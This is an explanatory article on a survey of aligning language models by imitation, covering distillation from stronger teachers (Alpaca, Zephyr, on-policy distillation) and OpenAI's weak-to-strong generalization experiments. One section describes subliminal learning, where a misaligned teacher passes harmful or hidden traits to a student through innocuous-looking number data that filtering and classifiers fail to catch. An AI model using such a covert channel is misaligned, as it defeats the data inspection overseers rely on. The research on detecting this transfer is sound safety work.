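# Boxi Cao's survey on aligning language models by imitation: strong-to-weak distillation and weak-to-strong generalization

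## The survey and its classification of imitation

Aligning a large language model (LLM) means training it so that its behavior fits what people intend and value. Developers usually do this after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. For years they have relied on people to write sample answers or to mark which of two answers is better. Behavior imitation replaces most of that labor with another model. Developers train a student model to reproduce the answers or preferences of a teacher model that already behaves well.

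*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) surveys imitation as one of four families of "automated alignment", its term for aligning a model with as little human annotation as possible. Of its thirteen authors, Boxi Cao, Keming Lu and Xinyu Lu share first authorship. Keming Lu and Bowen Yu worked at Alibaba, and the other eleven worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, most of them in the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory of its Institute of Software. According to his home page, Cao has been a doctoral candidate in that laboratory since 2019 and is interested in how language models store knowledge and in alignment and evaluation.

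Cao and colleagues posted the preprint on 3 June 2024 and revised it on 17 July and 3 September. No journal seems to have published it since. The computer science bibliography dblp listed the survey only as a preprint when its page on Boxi Cao was last updated in March 2026. The survey's coverage therefore ends in the late summer of 2024.

### The problem with human labels

Developers align models with two kinds of data: instructions paired with good responses, and sets of responses to the same instruction with a record of which one people prefer. Both are expensive because annotators must work carefully and to a high standard. Cao and colleagues argue that spending more would not fix the method, for two reasons. First, as models approach or pass the ability of ordinary annotators, developers need scarcer experts to write examples the models can still learn from, and each example helps less.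 Second, people lose the ability to judge responses. An annotator who cannot tell which of two answers is better will still pick one, but the choice no longer reflects what people need. Researchers call supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to judge unaided "scalable oversight".

These difficulties need different remedies. A strong, well-behaved model can cheaply write good examples for training a weaker one, which solves the shortage of examples. This doesn't help a developer training the most capable model in existence, because there is no stronger model to teach it.

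The survey sorts methods by where the alignment signal comes from:

- **Inductive bias.** The signal comes from the model itself, on the strength of some assumption about how such models work, for instance that an answer reached by several separate lines of reasoning is probably right.
- **Behavior imitation.** Another model, already aligned, provides answers or preferences for the student to copy.
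- **Model feedback.** Other models assess what the target model produces, with a numerical score, a verdict of right or wrong, or a written critique.
- **Environment feedback.** The signal comes from surroundings such as software tools, simulated societies, public opinion or a physical environment.

People still write the seed examples and principles for these methods, and Cao and colleagues regard human oversight as necessary even when the signals are generated automatically.

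### From instructions to a trained student

Imitation has three steps. Developers first collect a large and varied set of instructions. They then run the teacher on these instructions to get responses or judgments about responses. Finally, they train the student, which the survey calls the "target model", on what the teacher produced.

When the teacher has written responses, the last step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer shows the student an instruction $x$ and the teacher's response $y$, and adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make that response more probable. The quantity to minimize is

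$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token (a word or part of a word), $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns. The loss falls as the student comes to predict the teacher's text token by token. It contains no examples of what to avoid.

Preference data supplies that contrast. Each item contains an instruction $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The older way to use such data, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can undermine the training that follows.

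Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), dispenses with the separate reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the same goal as RLHF: find a model that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the student as it stood before preference training. That problem has an exact solution,

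$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right).$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward responses. The constant $\beta$ controls how tightly it stays near the reference, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

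Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, however, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for two responses to one instruction, it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the student and the reference model alone:

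$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data set. At the start, the student equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. The loss falls only if the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start.

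In its original tests, DPO performed as well as or better than existing RLHF methods, with almost no tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well it generalizes to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward model. DPO is useful for imitation because its formula is the same whether a person, a stronger model or a weaker model judged the pair of responses.

### The branches of the category

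Cao and colleagues divide imitation as follows:

- Instruction construction
  - in-context generation
  - instruction evolution
  - instruction backtranslation
- Strong-to-weak distillation
  - response-guided
  - preference-guided: score-based, refine-based or source-based
- Weak-to-strong alignment
  - a weak model produces the signal
  - a weak model guides a strong one in producing the signal
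  - transfer from easy tasks to hard ones

Instruction construction serves both of the other branches. In-context generation means showing a model a few human-written instructions and asking for more, as the Self-Instruct method does. One variant, LLM2LLM, makes the set harder over time by adding examples that the student got wrong. Instruction evolution rewrites existing instructions according to fixed principles to make them more complex. Backtranslation takes an existing passage, such as a web page, treats it as the response, and has a model guess the instruction it would answer. A student trained on these pairs copies human prose rather than a teacher's answers, unless the developer also has a model rewrite the passage.

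In response-guided distillation, a stronger teacher model answers instructions and the student model trains on the answers. Developers have used it for general instruction-following (Stanford Alpaca is an early case), mathematics, programming and using software tools. The conversations in the Baize and UltraChat data sets came from two copies of ChatGPT talking to each other, with one playing the user.

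Preference-guided distillation was developed because copying a teacher's responses does little to align a student with human preferences, according to evidence cited by Cao and colleagues. In the score-based form, the teacher rates several responses, and the ratings determine which one is preferred. The standard example is UltraFeedback, a data set with ratings by GPT-4. In the refine-based form, a model improves a response, and the improved version becomes the preferred response in a pair. Source-based methods infer a response's quality from its source instead of judging each response individually. They use rules of thumb, such as that a larger model usually writes a better answer than a smaller one.

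In the simplest weak-to-strong design, a weak model labels data and a stronger model trains on the labels, as Burns and colleagues did in 2023. The weak model's mistakes then enter the training data directly. In the guiding design, the weak model has a smaller role. It may select which examples the strong model trains on, an idea based on a finding that weak and strong models largely agree about which instructions are difficult. In a method called SAMI, it writes the principles to which developers then align a stronger model. In easy-to-hard work, researchers instead train a model on problems easy enough to label reliably and test it on harder ones.

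### Where the classes overlap

The survey classifies imitation methods by the relative capability of the two models involved, so the same method can fall into either category. For example, training a student model by DPO on another model's rankings of responses is strong-to-weak distillation if the ranking model is more capable, and weak-to-strong alignment if the student is. The chapter on imitation gives no measure of capability, and it uses "smaller" and "weaker" almost interchangeably, although a small model trained for programming may outperform a larger general model at that task.

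Teacher and student differ in alignment as well as capability. The survey describes the weak teacher as typically "smaller but aligned", so it is less capable than the student but better aligned, whereas a strong teacher is ahead in both. A single scale from weak to strong hides this difference, which matters when asking whether a weak supervisor could align a stronger model without being better aligned itself. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that most existing methods still need a sufficiently aligned weak model.

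The methods Aligner and MetaAligner show that strong-to-weak distillation and weak-to-strong alignment can overlap. The survey lists both methods under refine-based distillation, where models such as GPT-4 revise responses to make preference data, and again under weak-to-strong alignment, where a much smaller aligned model improves the responses of stronger ones. One method can fit both categories because a strong model can prepare the corrections that teach a small model to correct other models' responses. The survey's companion reading list, icip-cas' *Awesome Automated Alignment* (2024), lists the two papers only under preference-guided distillation, although both titles include "weak-to-strong correction".

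The survey's chapters on imitation and model feedback also overlap. Both cover data ranked by an AI model, and four works (Zephyr, CycleAlign, Safer-Instruct and a method by Kim and colleagues) appear in both. The survey does not separate the chapters by whether the rankings are used to train a reward model, which would count as feedback, or to train the student directly, which would count as imitation. That rule would put Zephyr under imitation alone, because it was trained directly on the rankings with DPO.

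Easy-to-hard work fits the idea of imitation least well. Cao and colleagues say it is "not classic behavior imitation". It addresses a weakness in the available labels and need not involve a weaker model. They include it because it also concerns how far limited supervision can reach. A method called ExPO fits poorly too. It extrapolates from a model's parameters before and after preference training, so the resulting model does not imitate a teacher's output.

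The division is still useful because it separates situations in which a developer can use a better model from those in which no better model exists, a difference that is decisive for scalable oversight. It is much less informative as a description of algorithms, and a result filed under one heading may depend on methods from the other.

### What "aligned" means in the survey

The survey's introduction describes alignment in the familiar way, as shaping a model's behavior to human intentions and values, with "helpful, harmless and honest" as the example. In a footnote to the chapter on inductive bias, Cao and colleagues broaden this description. They write that they expect a model's helpfulness to keep improving, and that the scope of alignment is "the post training process rather than steering the models". The survey's first version had "post-pretraining process" instead. On this reading,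 nearly any training after pretraining is alignment, which explains why the imitation chapter includes data sets for school mathematics and code generation.

A claim that imitation has "aligned" a student may then mean that it refuses dangerous requests, chats more agreeably or solves more equations. A student can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. Some evidence for this comes from AutoAlign, an open-source toolkit from the same laboratory, which Lu, Xu and colleagues presented in *AUTOALIGN* (2025) at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They took the term "automated alignment" from the survey, and six of the survey's authors, though not Cao, worked on the toolkit. AutoAlign generates instructions, builds training signals from them, trains models by supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and evaluates the results.

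Lu and colleagues compared imitation with a method that has no teacher, using Qwen-2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. Training on UltraChat's conversations raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation graded out of 10, from 5.03 to 7.34. In the method without a teacher, the model answered each instruction twice, once under a system message asking for a good response and once under a message asking for a bad one, and then trained on the contrast by DPO. It scored 7.29, so imitation had almost no advantage on conversation alone.

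Other abilities changed very differently. icip-cas' *AutoAlign* (2024), the toolkit's documentation, reports that the UltraChat model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 61.59 to 20.73. The self-taught model's score fell less, to 35.98, but it lost far more on grade-school mathematics, dropping from 79.76 to 52.31, while the UltraChat model dropped only to 77.41. These are single runs on one base model, so the exact sizes of the changes mean little, but describing both models only as "aligned" would leave out most of what the training did.

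Safety also has to be measured separately. When Lu and colleagues had an early Mistral model criticize and revise its own harmful answers according to written principles, its score on a safety benchmark rose from 0.54 to 0.86. The conversation scores for Qwen don't show whether imitation would also raise a model's safety score.

In 2026 Anthropic described work with a narrower target and a different kind of automation, in which AI agents carry out alignment research themselves. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a fix for one alignment failure, trains a target model for about 30 minutes, and tries to improve the model's results on safety benchmarks over many rounds. The rules forbid the agents to distill behavior from themselves or from any stronger model, which excludes the strong-to-weak half of the survey's imitation category.

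## Copying a stronger model, and whether the teacher sets the limit

Alpaca, released in March 2023, was trained on a stronger model's answers. Zephyr, released that October, was trained on a stronger model's judgments as well. Both were cheap to build, and they show what a student model does and doesn't learn from its teacher.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Alpaca's training data came from a method that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Instruct*. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one example, to start a pool of tasks. At every step, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and used them to prompt GPT-3 for more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it generated the label first and then an input to match, because when it wrote the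 input first, it favored one label. For example, when prompted for examples of grammar checking, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences.

A filter kept a new instruction only if its wording differed enough from every instruction already in the pool (a ROUGE-L similarity below 0.7). It also removed tasks about images or graphs, which a text model usually cannot handle, and examples that gave different outputs for the same input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. When one author checked 200 of them, 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable, and 54% of the examples were right in every part.

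Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own filtered output, without a stronger teacher. Its score on a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations. Much of the gain came from learning to answer at all, since the original GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping. The researchers then had a stronger model, text-davinci-003, rewrite the outputs. GPT-3 trained on the rewritten data did 10% better in human ratings than GPT-3 trained on its own outputs.

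In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the stronger model from the start. Text-davinci-003 wrote 52,000 instructions and answers from the same 175 seed tasks, for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and its teacher's 89 times.

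That near-tie overstates how much Alpaca had learned. Taori and colleagues noticed that it made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974. Alpaca did learn to give short answers, as its teacher did.

Other developers evolved their instructions, as in Evol-Instruct, or generated them by backtranslation. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added a step to backtranslation in which the model that wrote the instructions also selects the best instruction-response pairs for training.

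### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six existing data sets, including 10,000 from Evol-Instruct. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, and had each one answer. They included weaker and stronger models of the same family because a student might otherwise learn to treat one family's style as a sign of quality.

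GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means expressing as much doubt as the answer deserves. GPT-4 worked from a written description of each score and had to give its reasons.

An invented example shows what happens to one prompt. Suppose the instruction is "Explain in two sentences why the Moon has phases", and the four answers receive these scores:

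| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: two clear, correct sentences | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 13B: correct, but six sentences long | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Alpaca 7B: one vague sentence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Falcon 40B: two sentences blaming Earth's shadow | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 |

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned such scores into pairs. The answer with the highest mean score, here GPT-3.5's, becomes the preferred response. The rejected response is picked at random from the other three, because always picking the worst would have made the pairs less varied and the two responses too easy to tell apart. If Llama 2's answer is picked, the pair mainly rewards keeping to two sentences, while Falcon's would make it reward getting the astronomy right. DPO then trains the student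 on the pairs without using the scores, so a gap of 0.75 counts the same as a gap of 2.25.

Tunstall and colleagues first fine-tuned the student, Mistral 7B, on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations, then ran DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. The fine-tuning was essential because a model trained with DPO alone learned nothing useful from the preferences.

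On MT-Bench, Zephyr scored 7.34, ahead of Llama 2 Chat 70B at 6.86. Llama was ten times larger, and Meta had trained it on a large amount of human feedback. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answer beats a reference answer, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons and GPT-3.5 won 89.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Zephyr was much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding. GPT-4 judged both chat tests and had also scored the training data, so part of Zephyr's success may be that it learned to write answers GPT-4 rates highly. Tunstall and colleagues did not test whether Zephyr was safe.

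### The argument for a ceiling

Cao and colleagues agree that distillation greatly reduces the need for human annotation and improves student models on many tasks. Their main objection is that the teacher limits how well aligned the student can become. They add that the student may inherit the teacher's biases, and that the training data are noisy because a model's output is partly random.

The argument that the teacher sets a ceiling rests on the loss function. In fine-tuning on a teacher's text, the loss is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. A student that reaches this minimum also copies the teacher's mistakes, because giving better answers than the teacher's doesn't lower the loss. A student that falls short of it is usually worse than the teacher.

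Early results fit this account. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), whom Tunstall and colleagues cite when noting that distilled models fall short of their teachers, found that imitation copied style better than factual accuracy or problem-solving. This explains why Alpaca nearly tied with a more factual teacher, and why Zephyr was good at conversation but poor at mathematics.

But the argument depends on the training data being a fair sample of what the teacher normally produces, and developers rarely train on such a sample. Self-Instruct prompted GPT-3 with good examples and threw out some of the bad results, and GPT-3 improved greatly by imitating the rest. Having a judge choose the best of four answers has a similar effect. A student trained that way can do better than any one of the models that wrote the answers, if the judge can recognize a good answer. The judge's ability to do so and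 the range of answers available then limit the student more than any one model's average answer does.

### Learning from the student's own text

In Alpaca's kind of training, called off-policy distillation, the student only ever studies text that the teacher wrote. Once deployed, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, and it has had no practice at that. On-policy distillation fixes the mismatch by having the student write and the teacher grade every token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, give the loss, which in the notation of the previous section is

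$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right],$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and the average is over responses that the student writes. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the logarithm is about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the logarithm is about −0.47, and training makes it more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem gives one reward at the end, for a right or wrong answer, and leaves the model to work out which of several thousand tokens deserved it. The price of the more detailed signal is that the developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often do not release.

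Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind the Qwen3 models, trained its smaller models with off-policy and on-policy distillation, which it calls "strong-to-weak distillation". It compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from the same 8B checkpoint. Distillation scored 74.4 on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, after 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning scored 67.6 after 17,920. This is strong evidence that distillation takes relatively little compute and can teach problem-solving as well as style. It doesn't show that a student can surpass its teacher, because Qwen's largest model scored 85.7 on the same exam.

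Qwen also measured pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. It rose after distillation but not after reinforcement learning. One reading is that reinforcement learning made the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while distillation enabled it to solve new ones.

Later experiments make that reading less certain. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, tested eight student-teacher pairs. Single-attempt accuracy rose in all eight. But with the largest number of attempts, the chance of at least one success fell by 2.5 to 7.9 percentage points in three of the four mathematics pairs. It rose in the fourth, and in all four pairs for coding and factual questions.

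A made-up example with two problems shows how both can happen at once. Before distillation, the student solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. Afterwards, it solves the easy one 70% of the time and the hard one 0.1%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from about 26% to 35%. With 64 attempts, the student is almost certain to solve the easy problem either way, but its chance of solving the hard one drops from 47% to 6%. Ge and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal can happen even when the teacher is more accurate than the student on every problem. So a student can move closer to a better teacher on average and still lose rare solutions it used to find.

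### Going past the teacher

Yang and colleagues tried to push students beyond their teachers on purpose. They showed that on-policy distillation is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a particular reward, namely how much more probable a response is under the teacher than under some reference model. A penalty for moving away from the reference balances the reward, and standard distillation weights the two equally. Yang and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor $\lambda$. The ideal student then satisfies, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

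$$\log \pi_\theta = \log \pi_T + (\lambda - 1)\left(\log \pi_T - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the student copies the teacher. With $\lambda$ above 1 it moves past the teacher, further away from the reference, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation. If the reference gives a response a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the student's target with $\lambda = 1.25$ is about 0.48 before rescaling.

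The student slightly outperformed its teacher when the two were the same size. Yang and colleagues made the teachers by applying reinforcement learning to a 4B Qwen3 model, once for mathematics and once for coding, then distilled each teacher back into the original model. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the student averaged 48.0 on four mathematics tests against its teacher's 46.0, and 62.1 on three coding tests against 61.2. An undertrained teacher does not seem to explain the gain, since another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's average only to 46.9. At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and results got worse.

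With a much larger teacher, the student came nowhere near it:

| Average on four mathematics tests | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Off-policy distillation | 13.5 | 35.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| With reward extrapolation | 25.4 | 45.3 |
| The 30B teacher | 59.7 | 59.7 |

So the teacher's level is not a strict limit, but the cases where students have passed it differ from ordinary strong-to-weak distillation. The same-size teacher was the student itself after extra training that used an outside check on whether its answers were correct. Extrapolation increased the improvement slightly.

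The 4B results also cast doubt on the idea that the teacher usually limits the student. The 4B model reached 48.0 with a teacher that scored 46.0, but only 45.3 with one that scored 59.7. The comparison is rough because these are separate experiments, but it suggests that a small model's capacity, or its mismatch with a very different teacher, can limit it long before the teacher's ability does. Reinforcement learning alone took the 4B model to 46.0, more than standard distillation from the 30B teacher achieved. Qwen's finding that distillation beats reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the models and on how long each method runs.

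### Traits that survive filtering

The survey's warning about inherited bias has held up better than its claim that the teacher limits the student. Some inherited habits are easy to see. Tunstall and colleagues first trained a model on all 1.47 million UltraChat conversations. It capitalized words wrongly and began answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out the unwanted responses and trained again.

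This kind of filtering works only if someone can see the problem. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Nature* that a student can acquire a trait from data with no visible trace of it, an effect they call subliminal learning. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they prompted GPT-4.1 to have a favorite animal or tree and had it generate only numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model.

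van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. It was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In the Qwen model, one student named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. For some animals the effect ran backwards, and the student named the teacher's favorite less often. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance.

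Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of subliminal learning. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the model favor cats in conversation and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in a way specific to that model. A student with the same internals can best predict those numbers by acquiring the same shift, which also makes it favor cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing, the trait barely transferred. On this account, a different model usually doesn't pick up the trait because its internal directions are different. In their experiments, subliminal learning appeared only with low-rank training, which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters, and not when they trained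 the whole model.

Cao and colleagues suggest better filtering and the use of several teachers to remedy a teacher's faults. Filtering example by example would probably not stop subliminal learning, since it occurred in Cloud and colleagues' experiments even though they had filtered their data. Examining the data set as a whole is more promising. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would make a given set of numbers most probable. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favorite animal. Their method also recovered traits from data that had failed to change the student, so it can reveal a risk that testing the student would miss.

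Using several teachers might dilute a hidden trait, but none of these experiments tested that. Hu and colleagues did mix the numbers with unrelated data, and some mixtures still changed the student. It probably matters more whether any teacher shares the student's base model, though Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of topics. What the extra teachers do also matters. In UltraFeedback, which the survey cites as an example of using several teachers, 17 models wrote the answers but only GPT-4 scored them, so any bias in its scoring could affect every preference pair.

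With reward extrapolation, students surpassed their teachers when each teacher was a retrained copy of the student. But hidden traits also transfer most readily when the teacher and student share a base model. The subliminal learning experiments used text that the teacher had written or selected, so they leave open whether hidden traits also transfer when the teacher grades the student's own text token by token.

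## Training a strong model on a weak model's signals

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested whether a weak model can teach a stronger one when no better teacher is available. They were working on superalignment, the problem of aligning systems more capable than humans. They had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

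A strong model might learn from a weak model's labels because a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task. The labels then only have to elicit that ability, and labels with many mistakes might be good enough for that. There was still good reason to expect this training to fail, since a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy every mistake in them.

### The three training runs

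Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, with no training beyond pretraining. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. For each task they did three training runs:

1. **Weak supervisor.** They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, then had it label examples it had not seen.
2. **Strong student.** They fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels.
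3. **Strong ceiling.** They fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 18 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 60%. A student no better than its supervisor would have a PGR of zero. Because PGR is a ratio, very different results can have the same PGR; accuracies of 88%, 89.2% and 90% also give 60%. A student with a PGR of 60% can still make many mistakes, and in the first example it is wrong more than twice as often as the ceiling model.

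### Results by task

Burns and colleagues took the language tasks from 22 public data sets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and converted them to yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap between the models even when it was very wide, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

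In chess, the models read the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to give the best next move. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. With the same supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. Some large students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

The third task was to predict which of two responses people preferred, using the data OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the models were fairly close in size. This task is the closest of the three to alignment, since RLHF relies on this kind of reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only the reward models' accuracy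 and did not train a language model with them.

As a partial remedy, they fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the responses, ignoring which ones people had preferred, before training it on the weak labels. This added 10 to 20 points to the PGR. Stopping training when test accuracy peaked brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that peak requires correct labels, which a real weak supervisor wouldn't have.

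### The confidence loss

A different remedy worked much better on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction converted to 1 (yes) if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 (no) otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a model's probabilities toward a target. The threshold changes so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes, because half of the correct answers were yes. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students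 and 0.5 for the others.

The formula trains the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's prediction and the student's own. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold and so counts as 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down toward 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, and the student's answer stays yes. The slow start matters because the student first has to learn the task from the weak labels.

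With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is likely because when a far more capable student confidently disagrees with its supervisor, the supervisor is usually wrong. That would also explain why the method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was smaller and its confidence less reliable. The method needs a task with only a few possible answers, in known proportions, so it doesn't carry over directly to writing a response.

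### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, which bridges a wide gap between supervisor and student in several small steps. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for a still larger one. They put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. This clearly helped in chess, most of all for the largest students. It helped only a little in early experiments on the language tasks, and it didn't help at all on reward modeling.

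This difference is consistent with the earlier results. Small steps help if students recover much more of a narrow gap than of a wide one. They did so in chess, but in reward modeling they recovered little of either gap.

### How much the students copied

The students picked up their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modeling with a wide gap, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had gone through the data once. It had not seen any example twice, so it was learning the pattern of the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing individual labels. On the language tasks with wide gaps, stopping training at the best moment, instead of at the point chosen using the weak labels, would have added about 15 points to the PGR. With the confidence loss, it would have added only about 5, which suggests that much of the method's benefit came from reducing this copying.

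Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the examples. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. A small model's errors may be hard for a large model to reproduce.

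To test how much this matters, Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. Students learned to ignore random mistakes and could become far more accurate than their labels. At the other extreme, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, making it trivial to copy. Average PGR then dropped from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. So the student's performance depends on how easily it can predict the supervisor's mistakes, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may predict human mistakes well.

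### How the survey describes the experiment

Cao and colleagues call the supervisor in this experiment "aligned", but Burns and colleagues had only fine-tuned it on correct labels for one task. A sentiment supervisor, for example, was trained to classify sentiment, not to be helpful or harmless. It counts as aligned only in the survey's broadest sense. The reward-modeling supervisors come closer to the ordinary sense because they had learned from human preferences. Their students recovered the least of the performance gap.

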